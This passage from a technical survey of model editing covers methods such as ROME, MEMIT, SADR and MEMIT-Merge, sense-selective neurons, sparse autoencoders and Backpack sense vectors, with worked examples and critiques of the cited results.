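The attention shortcut brought success close to 100% on the hard half, but it was unnecessary and harmful on the easy half. The unedited model scores about 55% on the last column, so blocking the shortcut removes much but not all of the damage.

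### Restraining the drift

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, Selective Attention Drift Restriction or SADR, leaves the update formula alone and adds a penalty to the search for $v_*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SADR}} = \sum_{l} \sum_{h \in H_l} D_{\text{KL}}\big(A_{l,h}\,\|\,A'_{l,h}\big)$$

$A_{l,h}$ is the last token's attention distribution in head $h$ of layer $l$ in the original model, and $A'_{l,h}$ is that distribution with the new value in place. The set $H_l$ contains only the heads that, with the new value, attend to the subject's last token more than any head in that layer did originally. Other heads can change freely, since some changes in attention may be harmless or even useful. Restraining every head gave worse results on both success and off-target effects.

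The table shows how often the true answer stayed ahead on other facts about the edited subject.

| Model | Unedited | ROME | ROME with SADR | MEMIT | MEMIT with SADR | PMET | PMET with SADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 79.73% | 11.94% | 27.75% | 25.78% | 34.68% | 27.68% | 33.33% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.66% | 29.38% | 47.67% | 17.44% | 35.38% | 19.84% | 34.68% |

SADR more than doubles ROME's score on GPT-J, but the edited model still ranks the new object above the true answer on most of these prompts. SADR does better when the edited sentence comes before a question about a different subject. On those prompts, it raises ROME's score on GPT-J from 30.42% to 49.35%, compared with 61.99% for the unedited model.

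SADR weakened the edit on paraphrases. The new object was still more probable than the old one in 96.36% of cases, down from 99.58%, but its average probability fell much more, from 76.93% to 53.73%. When Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty, SADR still offered a better trade-off between success and off-target effects than adjusting ROME's own settings did.

The remaining problem may not involve attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that an edit can erase or obscure other knowledge about the subject. This is plausible because ROME replaces the layer's entire output for the name, and its objective protects only the continuation of "Eiffel Tower is a". A more complete penalty could include prompts about the tower's colour, height and architect, though whoever edits the model would have to list the facts to protect. Similarly, a penalty covering French and Spanish might have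 helped the LoRAs trained to remove German.

### Several edits to one subject

An editor may also want to change several facts about one name, for example after someone changes job, employer and city. The edits then compete for a single key. If $k$ should produce $v_1$ for one new fact and $v_2$ for another, no matrix can do both. ROME makes the edits in turn, and the second replaces $v_1$ with $v_2$, which it chose without any reward for keeping the first new fact. MEMIT makes them together, and the least-squares solution to

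$$\min_{\hat W}\; \|\hat W k - v_1\|^2 + \|\hat W k - v_2\|^2$$

is the average of the two values, which may produce neither fact.

*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (Duan, Duan et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark for this case with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 facts for each, compared with 1.1 in CounterFact. After a series of edits, the first edit scored much lower if the last one was about the same subject than if it was about a different one. Of the six methods the paper tested, only ROME, MEMIT and PMET had this problem. For pairs of edits to the same subject in GPT-J, the keys had a cosine similarity close to 1. The other three methods don't derive their changes from a key in this way, though they were also less effective to begin with.

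Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, isolated the effect of sharing a subject by inserting the same relations and objects twice, once for a hundred different people and once all for "John Smith". MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply with two edits to the same subject and fell below 50% at ten. With a hundred edits on GPT-J, it was 27% when they all shared a subject and 100% when every subject was different.

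Their remedy gives up on separate values. MEMIT-Merge searches for one vector that makes all the new objects likely, each after its own prompt:

$$v = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{j} -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j)$$

At batch sizes where MEMIT succeeded about half the time, this approach kept success above 90%. With a hundred edits to one subject, however, its success rate was between 51% and 71%, depending on the model. The partial success shows that a single output at the name can hold several new facts, and that later layers can select the right one when the question arrives. So a selective edit is possible even with a shared key, but the selection then depends entirely on the value and the later attention.

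Merged edits can also fail when the prompt is reworded. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that a model may complete the edited sentence correctly but revert when a user asks for the same fact in a question or an instruction. In Qwen2.5-7B, they measured how far the new value could move before the model stopped giving the new answers. The average was 92.9 for single edits and 23.3 for merged ones. Rewording the prompt moved the edited layer's contribution by about 26.1, slightly more than the average limit for merged edits.

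Liu and colleagues attribute part of that movement to the covariance term. The keys for different wordings of a fact had cosine similarities between 0.88 and 0.92, so rewording a fact changed its key only a little. But $C^{-1}$ magnifies differences in directions where keys rarely vary. In the two-dimensional example, if a question about the tower's location had the key $(2, 0)$, that key would have a cosine similarity of 0.89 with $k_*$. The question would receive 80% of the edit with the identity matrix but only 50% with $C$.

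Replacing $C$ with the identity in Qwen2.5-7B cut the movement from 26.1 to 17.4, back within the limit. Liu and colleagues argue that the replacement is safe because the keys of different subjects are almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04. The example needed $C$ to protect the Louvre because its key was much closer than that to the subject's key. Closely related landmarks in a real model could also be closer than the average pair, so an editor should check the names nearest to the subject before dropping $C$.

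These measurements mean that the key groups prompts in the wrong way. "The Eiffel Tower is located in" has the same key at the name as "The Eiffel Tower is painted", which is about a different fact, but a different key from "Answer this question: in which city is the Eiffel Tower?", which is about the same fact. An edit to the tower's location should act on both location prompts and not on the paint prompt. But the condition $m(k)$ gives its full response to the paint prompt and a weaker or stronger one to the question.

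### Whether the old fact is still there

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, argue that attention drift is how the edits work, not, as Wang and colleagues treat it, a side effect that an editor can restrain. To look for a set of weights that many edits have in common, they used 3,000 edits to train one mask, a grid of ones and zeros that keeps or deletes individual entries of the edited matrix. They trained it to make the original object more likely than the new one while deleting few weights and changing the model's other behaviour little. They then applied it to 1,700 edits not used in training.

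| Method | Model | Share of the matrix deleted | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% |

"Reversed" means only that the original object became more likely than the new one. On a stricter measure, the masked model's most likely next token matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of unseen cases.

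A mask that only deletes weights in one matrix has little room to store the right answers for 1,700 subjects it wasn't trained on, so the answers must come from what the edit left in the model. Holmov and colleagues therefore conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the original fact rather than overwrite it. However, the test edits used the same ten relations as the training edits, so it is less certain that one mask would also reverse edits to other kinds of fact.

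They then traced which parts of GPT-2 XL and Llama supported each answer. After an edit, later attention layers contributed far more to the new object than they normally do to a true one, while the later MLPs behaved much as before. The mask removed that excess and left the MLP contributions largely intact. Cao, Wang and Schütze found a compatible pattern across four editing methods in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, with attention in the middle and late layers doing most to promote the new object, and attention and MLPs together suppressing the old one.

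Holmov and colleagues also applied the mask while ROME was making its edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They infer that edits need the weights the mask deletes, which is probably true of many edits but not all, since 38% still succeeded. In the earlier experiment, blocking the attention shortcut in GPT-2 XL likewise left about half of the edits with a probability above 95%.

If suppression is the usual mechanism, it would explain why the edit damages other facts about the tower. An edit that works by drawing attention to the name will do so for every question about the name. Suppression would also make the edit easier to undo, on purpose or by accident. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that ROME gave its new objects a probability above 99%, compared with around 60% for facts the model had learned in its original training. Yet when the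 researchers then trained the model on other text, it retained the original facts better than the edited ones.

### Edits that act in too few contexts

ROME's condition is too broad because it responds to the name whatever the question. Training on ordinary text can make the condition too narrow. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on passages that each contained several new facts, using fine-tuning, LoRA and a variant of LoRA. When asked about the facts one by one, the models recalled those from the start of a passage best and later ones much less well, with scores for matching the correct answer dropping by up to 56.0%.

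The models had learned the later facts, but recalling them depended on the text that came before. When Zhou and colleagues put the preceding part of the passage before the question, without including the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. For example, if a passage gives the Eiffel Tower's date of construction and then its new location, New York, a model trained on it may associate New York with the tower and the date together, and fail when a user asks only about the tower.

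Zhou and colleagues prove that a single step of gradient descent can have this effect in a simplified transformer. To see why, let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $p$ representing the relevant token, the tower, and $q$ the incidental context. During training the model attends equally to both, so its activation is $h = 0.5p + 0.5q$. Before the edit, the old answer's output row is $4p$ and the new answer's is zero. A gradient step moves the new answer's row along $h$, say to $6h = 3p + 3q$.

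| Context (invented figures) | Activation | Score of old answer | Score of new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower and incidental context | $0.5p + 0.5q$ | 2 | 3 |
| Tower alone | $p$ | 4 | 3 |

The new answer outscores the old one only in the training context. Its score is the same in both rows, but the old association regains its full strength when the incidental context no longer dilutes it. Nothing in the training data indicated that $q$ was irrelevant, just as nothing in ten passages about emoticons indicated how a LoRA should handle clock times.

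Splitting the passages into separate sentences helped later facts slightly but damaged earlier ones, perhaps because a sentence that begins with "It" no longer identifies its subject. Training on paraphrases made recall worse throughout. Zhou and colleagues had more success with a penalty that compares two predictions for each next token, one from the whole preceding passage and one from only the last $k$ tokens:

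$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1}, \dots, x_t)\big)$$

This penalty pushes the model to predict the new fact from a short window of nearby words. Together with a second penalty that protects unrelated knowledge, it reduced the dependence on context by 45.2% and raised editing success by roughly a quarter. The window must be long enough to include the subject's name, or the penalty would reward the model for predicting "New York" regardless of which tower the text is about.

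Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found in *The Tokens Remember* that an edit that works across wordings may still not carry over when the same string is split into different tokens.

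## Changing one meaning of an ambiguous word

All facts about the Eiffel Tower share a key because the model usually reads the name before the question. An ambiguous word can be easier to edit, since the words that settle its meaning often come before it. In "she paid the cheque into the bank" and "he fished from the river bank", the last token is the same, but the model has already read "cheque" or "river". To change what the model predicts about financial banks without changing what it predicts about river banks, an editor needs a condition that is met by only one of these senses.

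### Sense edits in image generators

White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, edited senses in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that encodes its prompts with a transformer called CLIP. They estimated a vector for each sense of a word from a few handwritten sentences, such as "a fruit bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a store". With $v_1$ and $v_2$ for the two sense vectors and $h$ for the word's encoding in a prompt, the edit towards the second sense is

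$$h' = h - Ph + \frac{\|v_2\|}{\|v_2^{\perp}\|}\, v_2^{\perp}$$

Here $P$ projects onto the plane that contains both sense vectors, and $v_2^{\perp}$ is the part of $v_2$ perpendicular to $v_1$. The edit removes the component in that plane and then adds the second sense.

For the prompt "a bass", the unedited model drew an instrument in 16 of 30 images and a fish in 14. Editing toward the instrument raised its count to 29, and editing toward the fish raised that count to 27. For "a seal on an envelope", the unedited model never drew a wax seal alone, while the edited model did so 21 times. White and Cotterell chose the prompts by hand, so the person editing decided when the edit applied. They counted only which sense appeared, so the edit's off-target effects are unknown.

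Adding context to the prompt is a simpler remedy. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova et al., 2025) tested 11 image generators on 171 ambiguous words and found both senses of a word in about 5% of images. Using a language model to expand the one-word prompts made this rarer in the one generator where it was tried.

### How context reaches the word

Attention carries information from the context to the ambiguous word. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied this with sentence pairs such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, a very small model, they found an attention head that gave the disambiguating word 76% of its attention on average. Disabling heads of this kind made the model worse at separating the senses. Some heads in the larger Pythia-410M were less affected when Rivière and Trott altered the sentences, for example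 by putting "kind of" between the adjective and the noun.

They left out ambiguous verbs because the word that shows which sense is meant comes after the verb. In "broke the promise", a model that processes text from left to right has no access to "promise" when it processes "broke". An edit at the verb therefore can't target one sense, just as an edit at the tower's name can't target one question when the question comes later.

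### Word form against meaning

Even when the clue comes first, the word itself may dominate the activation. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap between two activations comes from a shared word form (the spelling) and how much from a shared meaning. They compared MLP neuron activations at the ambiguous word in four kinds of sentence pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
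|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (lender) twice | "bank" (lender) and "bank" (riverside) |
| **Different word** | A word and its synonym | Two unrelated words |

Ait Hou and Hwa took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have labelled the sense of each word. They used 407 nouns and verbs, with 5 to 15 sentences for each sense, though only 251 of the words had a usable synonym. They tested nine models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In all nine, two senses of one word had more similar activations on average than two synonyms did. In Llama 2 70B, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for two senses of the same word and 0.076 for synonyms.

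To compare layers, they divide this gap by the full range of overlap:

$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each $M$ is the average overlap for one kind of pair. If a shared word adds $a$ to the overlap and a shared meaning adds $b$, then $R_{\text{lex}}$ equals $(a-b)/(a+b)$. Word form's share of the combined effect is $a/(a+b)$, or $(1+R_{\text{lex}})/2$. In GPT-2, $R_{\text{lex}}$ falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so word form's share falls from about 87% to 65%. In ELECTRA, which reads text in both directions, $R_{\text{lex}}$ instead drops to 0.25 halfway through the layers and then rises to 0.54.

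Ait Hou and Hwa argue that the models do more than inherit this overlap from the embedding table, because the ratio in GPT-2's first layer (0.74) is slightly higher than in the embeddings alone (0.71). But the ratio falls to 0.63 by the second layer, which looks more like the model inheriting the word form and then gradually mixing it with meaning.

The size of the effect also depends on the sentences. If nothing before "bank" indicates which sense is meant, GPT-2's activations can't separate the senses, however well the model handles meaning. Synonyms also rarely mean exactly the same thing, which lowers the overlap that the experiment attributes to meaning. The result still matters to anyone editing the model, because an edit that responds to an average "bank" activation will respond strongly to both senses.

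### Sense-selective and sense-blind neurons

A few neurons do separate the senses. For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa gave every neuron $j$ a sense selectivity index:

$$\text{SSI}_j = \frac{|\mu_A^j - \mu_B^j|}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^j}$$

The index is the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two senses, divided by its typical spread within a sense. A neuron is sense-selective if its index is above 2, and sense-blind if its index is below 0.5 and its activation is above the median. For example, suppose the spread is 0.8. A neuron that averages 3 when "bank" means a lender and 1 when it means a riverside has an index of 2.5, so it is sense-selective. A neuron that averages 3 and 2.8 has an index of 0.25.

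Fewer than 1% of neurons are selective for a given word, or 22 to 27 of the 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 layer. A list this short is unreliable if it is based on only a few sentences. If neurons' activations were normally distributed and unrelated to the word's sense, about one neuron in a layer would score above 2 by chance with ten sentences per sense, and about 40 would with five. Anyone editing the model should therefore check the chosen neurons on new sentences.

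Despite their name, sense-blind neurons also contain information about a word's sense. In one test, a simple classifier identified the sense with 91.1% accuracy from selective neurons, 68.9% from random ones and 41.9% from blind ones. But in a second test, on 20 nouns in Wikipedia sentences, accuracy for GPT-2 was 89.8% from the most selective quarter of neurons, 88.3% from all neurons and 83.6% from blind ones. Many neurons together can separate the senses well even if each does so poorly, so leaving the blind neurons unchanged protects the other sense less than one might expect.

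### Removing the neurons for one sense

Ait Hou and Hwa tested whether selective neurons affect the model's predictions by disabling them in GPT-2. At the ambiguous word, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons across all layers with those neurons' averages over the dataset. They then measured the change in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, on sentences with each sense. Specificity is the absolute difference between the two changes. The results are averages over 53 words:

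| Neurons disabled | Selective for A | Selective for B | Sense-blind | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity change, sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Perplexity change, sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

They report that disabling selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as disabling blind ones, dividing the mean specificity of the two selective groups, 1.59, by that of the blind neurons, 0.24. However, random neurons score higher than blind ones, so blind neurons are a weak baseline. Disabling selective neurons is about 5.0 times as specific as disabling random ones.

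Most of that advantage comes from sense B. The neurons for sense A are only about twice as specific as random ones. Disabling random neurons also changed the perplexity on sense A more than disabling the A-selective neurons did (0.64 against 0.55), though in the opposite direction. Because specificity is an absolute difference, random neurons get a positive score without favouring the intended sense.

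Results for single words look more dramatic, but a large ratio can reflect a small absolute difference. For ten words in one layer of GPT-2, selective neurons were 5 to 72 times as specific as blind ones. For "match", the ratio was 5.5, but the blind neurons' specificity was 0.010, so the selective neurons' specificity was a perplexity difference of only about 0.055.

A separate measure gives clearer support. With no neurons disabled, GPT-2 favoured words that fit the right sense, such as "loan" or "river" for the two senses of "bank", 73% of the time. Disabling selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while disabling blind ones lowered it by less than one. But the effect may weaken in larger models. In models of up to 345 million parameters, disabling selective neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as disabling blind or random ones, measured by KL divergence.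 In models of 12 to 13 billion parameters, it changed them only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

### Limiting a ROME edit to one sense

ROME, the rank-one method for editing facts, responds to all the neurons in a word's key. Ait Hou and Hwa tried restricting it to sense-selective neurons. To see why this might help, suppose a layer has three neurons: one for the word "bank", one for lenders and one for riversides. The keys for the two senses are

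$$k_{\text{lender}} = (3, 2, 0), \qquad k_{\text{riverside}} = (3, 0, 2)$$

With the identity matrix in place of the covariance term, an edit to the lender sense also affects the riverside sense, at $9/13$ (69%) of its full strength. If the edit can use only the two sense neurons, its read direction is $(0, 2, 0)$ and it does not affect the riverside sense. But fewer neurons must then produce the same change in output, so the weights have to change by 1.8 times as much. This larger change also affects the output on any other text that activates the lender neuron.

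The benefit in practice was much smaller than in this example. Ait Hou and Hwa changed the model's prediction for one sense and scored how well the edit spared the other:

| Neurons the edit may change | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Sense-selective only | 0.540 |
| All (ordinary ROME) | 0.519 |
| Sense-blind only | 0.512 |

The improvement over ordinary ROME is small, at 0.021 or about 4%, though a difference at least this consistent would be rare if the restriction had no effect (p = 0.002). Even in the best layer, the gain was only 0.046. The best and worst sets of neurons differ by only 0.028, probably because information about the sense is spread over so many neurons.

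The restriction is therefore only a refinement. An edit that badly damages the other sense will probably still damage it with the restriction, so the editor has to test both senses either way. The restriction also requires labelled sentences for every word the editor wants to change, so it is most useful when those sentences already exist and small side effects matter.

Another option is to remove the word form from the activations before choosing a condition. Ait Hou and Hwa estimated the directions that represent word form by subtracting the average activation of a word's synonym from that of the word itself, for 62 words. Removing the 20 main directions lowered $R_{\text{lex}}$ from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. But they also report that similarity rose between senses of the same word and fell between synonyms, which would widen the gap they say the removal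 narrowed. Reversing the signs of both changes makes the GPT-2 figures agree, so this is probably a reporting error. They didn't test an edit that uses these directions.

### What sparse autoencoders separate

Neurons may simply be the wrong unit. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers have used to find features for single languages, are meant to split activations into parts with one meaning each. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, describe the standard design. Merging some constants, the SAE computes the strength of feature $i$ from an activation $x$ and then rebuilds the activation from all the features:

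$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $w_i$ is the feature's read direction and $d_i$ its write direction. Unlike a subcomponent from parameter decomposition, a feature has a threshold, set by $b_i$, below which it is exactly zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards using few features. Neither term measures meaning, so training will tend to keep a single feature for the word "bank" if it helps to reconstruct both senses with few features.

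Ait Hou and Hwa looked in published SAEs for features that blend the senses of an ambiguous word. They counted a feature as active for a word if it fired in over 30% of the sentences for either sense, and as blending the senses if it fired for both with a selectivity index below 0.5. Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of active features blended the senses in GPT-2, and 19% to 36% in Pythia-410M. An SAE with four times as many features gave similar results for GPT-2. Strengthening or suppressing one of these blended features will change both senses.

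Ait Hou and Hwa's main example is feature 5132 in layer 8 of GPT-2 (counting from zero). It fires about equally for both senses of 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "cell". Its automatic label describes a narrow group of words that intensify a sound or a size, but the feature is active on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes word form. That seems doubtful, because a feature that responds to both "foot" and "church" doesn't identify either word.

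*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) suggests other explanations. It examines features that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. Some track the position in a sentence or paragraph, some the part of speech, and others the current topic or the model's uncertainty about the next token. Feature 5132 could be one of these, in which case it blends senses because it has little to do with particular words. Either way, it would be a poor choice for an edit.

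Minegishi and colleagues tested whether the strongest feature identifies a word's sense. They ran 1,112 pairs of sentences through GPT-2. Both sentences in a pair contained the same word, with the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. If the strongest feature does identify the sense, it should be the same in both sentences only when the word's meaning is the same. For astronauts walking in outer "space", the strongest feature promoted words such as "flight" and "shuttle". For the "space" between someone's teeth, the strongest feature promoted "Layout" and "occupied".

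Accuracy improved with more features until the SAE had about 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, or about 49,000 for GPT-2. This fits with Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison, where the smaller SAE had about 32,000 features and was already near that point. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, newer designs that are meant to give better reconstruction with fewer active features, did worse than the standard design at matching features to senses, so reconstruction score alone isn't enough to choose an SAE for editing.

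Features from deeper layers and from attention outputs differed more often when the meanings differed. But this score is flawed because an SAE with random features would also give different features for different senses. Attention features did worse on a score that also requires the same feature for the same sense. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may also reflect something other than the word's meaning.

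Results also depend on the choice of SAE in other ways. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that features responding to a single token were 46 times rarer in one published collection of SAEs, LlamaScope, than in another, GemmaScope, for models of similar size. Even on the same model, removing such a feature could destroy the prediction of its token with one type of SAE, while with another type, other features quickly made up for the loss. The share of sense-blending features in GPT-2 and Pythia may therefore be a poor guide to other SAEs.

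### Using features that overlap

A feature that fires for both senses can still be useful if it fires more strongly for one. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, suppress a feature in proportion to the probability that its current strength comes from the unwanted concept:

$$x' = (1 - \pi(x))\,x, \qquad \pi(x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unwanted})}{\sum_c p(x \mid c)}$$

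Here $x$ is the strength of one feature, and the sum runs over all the concepts considered. If a strength of 4 is nine times as likely for a lender as for a riverside, $\pi$ is 0.9 and the edit keeps a tenth of the feature. If a strength of 2 is equally likely for both, the edit keeps half. The edit leaves strengths far from the unwanted concept's usual range unchanged, because there is too little data there to estimate the probabilities.

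With graded suppression, editing SAE features was more precise than making the same edits to ordinary neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When the edits switched features or neurons off entirely, editing features was more precise in only 19 of 40. The concepts tested were categories such as parts of speech, news topics and emotions, so how well the method works on word senses is unknown. Different categories also still often shared features. The four parts of speech, for example, shared about 18% of their most active features, compared with 38% of their most active neurons.

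SAEs can also learn from longer stretches of text. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note that a feature for "wait" may fire both when a model reconsiders its reasoning and in "Please wait by the entrance". They trained SAEs on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens. This raised the share of features with a consistent meaning beyond surface wording from 17.2%, for an SAE trained on single tokens, to 34.8%. However, averaging removes the exact position of each token, so such a feature could help determine whether a passage is about finance but not where the word "bank" appears in it.

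### The sense of a predicted word

So far the model has been reading the ambiguous word. An editor may instead want to change when the model writes it, for example to make "bug" less likely for insects but not for software faults. Every sense of "bug" shares one row of the unembedding. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, trained an SAE on these rows to split each one into features it shares with other tokens:

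$$u_{\text{bug}} = \mu + \sum_i z_i d_i + r$$

Here $\mu$ is the average row, $z_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the row for "bug", and $r$ is the error. The token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final activation $h$, so feature $i$ contributes $z_i\,(d_i \cdot h)$ to it. This contribution depends on context because $h$ does, even though the row is fixed. In Qwen3.5-2B, insect features contribute more in a sentence about insects, and software features contribute more in one about programming.

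These differences were large enough to identify a word's sense in new sentences. With eight features per sense, balanced accuracy was 89.9% for Qwen3.5-2B, 92.3% for Qwen3.5-9B and 79.8% for a reasoning model based on Llama 8B. Features chosen with shuffled sense labels reached about 41%, and the full final activation reached 92.0% to 97.1%.

They used the features only to explain predictions, but the formula also suggests an edit. Subtracting $z_i d_i$ from the row for "bug" would remove exactly that feature's contribution to the logit, which is large only where the context supports it. An editor could remove the insect features this way and leave the software ones in place. The edit would have the usual risks of changing the unembedding, and in a model with tied embeddings it would also affect how the model processes "bug" in its input.

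## Giving each word several editable vectors

An ordinary model has a single vocabulary entry for all the senses of "bank". In *Backpack Language Models*, Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) designed a model that gives each token 16 vectors instead of one. These "sense vectors" are the same in every text, and the context determines only how much weight each one gets. An editor can therefore change one use of a word at a time by editing its vocabulary entries, provided that the model keeps different uses in different vectors.

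### How a Backpack makes a prediction

A Backpack looks up the sense vectors $c_1(x), \dots, c_{16}(x)$ of every token $x$ in the text so far and adds them up with weights. At position $i$ the result is

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\,\sum_{\ell=1}^{16} \alpha_{\ell i j}\; c_\ell(x_j)$$

The weight $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ sets how much sense vector $\ell$ of the token at position $j$ contributes to the prediction at position $i$. An ordinary transformer computes these weights from the text up to position $i$. They are never negative, and for each $\ell$ they add up to one across the positions. The logit of a token $w$ is then

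$$u_w \cdot o_i = \sum_{j,\,\ell} \alpha_{\ell i j}\,\big(u_w \cdot c_\ell(x_j)\big)$$

where $u_w$ is the token's unembedding row. The bracket on the right is the score that one sense vector gives to $w$, and it doesn't depend on context. To see what a sense vector does, an editor can list the tokens with the highest scores. For "science", one vector promotes "fiction" and "denial", another "replication" and "citation", and another "settled". Vectors with the same number tend to have similar roles across words. Number 3 often promotes the next word of a common phrase, such as "cutter" after "pizza", and number 7 promotes associations with names, such as "macOS" and "iCloud" for "Apple". This may be because a single small network computes all 804,112 sense vectors from the embedding table.

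The largest Backpack that Hewitt and colleagues trained has 170 million parameters, 124 million of them in the transformer that computes the weights. It predicts web text about as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters (perplexity 20.1 against 20.2), but takes about 1.4 times as long to run. It did worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%) but better at predictions that depend on distant words.

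### What the weights add to a vocabulary edit

Suppose an editor adds a vector $d$ to sense vector $\ell$ of the token $x$. The output becomes

$$o_i' = o_i + \Big(\sum_{j:\, x_j = x} \alpha_{\ell i j}\Big)\, d$$

The sum in the bracket determines how strongly the edit applies in each context. When a context gives this sense vector almost no weight, the edit does almost nothing.

Only the unembedding comes after the sum, so no later layer can distort the edit, as layer 3 could in the emoticon model. The edit also doesn't change the weights in the sum, because the transformer computes them from the embeddings, not from the sense vectors. So an editor can calculate the exact change in every logit for any text.

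This condition, unlike ROME's, can also depend on the words after a name. A Backpack computes its weights at the position where it makes the prediction, so the tower's sense vectors can have different weights after "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower is painted". Editing the tower's location can then leave its colour unchanged, but only if the two facts rely on different sense vectors.

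An experiment on gender bias compared this kind of edit with a change to an ordinary embedding. Sense vector 10 of "nurse", "CEO" and many other job titles promotes the stereotypical pronoun. Hewitt and colleagues used 13 prompts such as "My CEO said that" and measured how many times more likely the favoured pronoun was than the other, so a ratio of 1 would mean no bias. Deleting vector 10 from the job title lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and fitting a separate strength for the vector for each job lowered it to 2.16. In the ordinary transformer, removing the direction between "he" and "she" from the job title's embedding lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72. Hewitt and colleagues couldn't explain why the Backpack was less biased before any edit. They wanted the edit to apply in every context, so the experiment shows that sense vectors are easy to edit but doesn't test whether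 such edits are selective.

### Replacing Apple with HP

Hewitt and colleagues also edited a fact, making the model associate the MacBook with HP instead of Apple. With $u_r$ for the row of the word to remove ("Apple") and $u_a$ for the row of the word to add ("HP"), each sense vector $c_\ell$ of "MacBook" becomes

$$\tilde c_\ell = c_\ell + \frac{c_\ell \cdot u_r}{\|u_r\|^2}\left(\frac{u_a}{\phi} - u_r\right), \qquad \phi = \frac{\|u_a\|^2}{\|u_r\|^2}$$

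The fraction in front measures how strongly the sense vector promotes "Apple". Subtracting that multiple of $u_r$ removes the Apple direction from the vector, and the other term adds the HP direction in its place. The factor $\phi$ corrects for the different lengths of the two rows. If the rows are at right angles, the score for "HP" rises by exactly as much as the score for "Apple" falls.

The paper's formula has the squared length of Apple's own sense vector in the denominator, and Hewitt's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*, repeats this. It is probably a mistake, since only dividing by $\|u_r\|^2$ removes the Apple direction completely.

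Take vectors of three numbers, with rows $(2, 0, 0)$ for "Apple", $(0, 1, 0)$ for "HP" and $(0, 0, 1)$ for "laptop", so that $\phi = 1/4$. Let "MacBook" have two sense vectors, $(3, 0, 1)$ for its maker and $(0, 0, 4)$ for the kind of product it is. The maker vector has a score of 6 for "Apple", and dividing by $\|u_r\|^2 = 4$ gives 1.5. The edit therefore adds

$$1.5 \times \big[(0, 4, 0) - (2, 0, 0)\big] = (-3, 6, 0)$$

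and the maker vector becomes $(0, 6, 1)$. The product vector has a score of 0 for "Apple", so the fraction is zero and the vector stays as it was. The table shows how much "MacBook" contributes to each logit before and after the edit.

| Prompt (invented figures) | Weight on maker vector | Weight on product vector | "Apple" | "HP" | "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The company behind the MacBook is" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.8 → 0 | 0 → 4.8 | 1.6 → 1.6 |
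| "The MacBook is a thin" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 → 0 | 0 → 0.6 | 3.7 → 3.7 |

In a real Backpack, every sense vector gives every token some score, so the edit slightly changes even vectors that have little to do with Apple. If a vector makes "Apple" less likely, the edited vector makes "HP" less likely instead. Words whose rows point partly in the same direction as Apple's, as the row for "iPhone" probably does, also lose some of their score.

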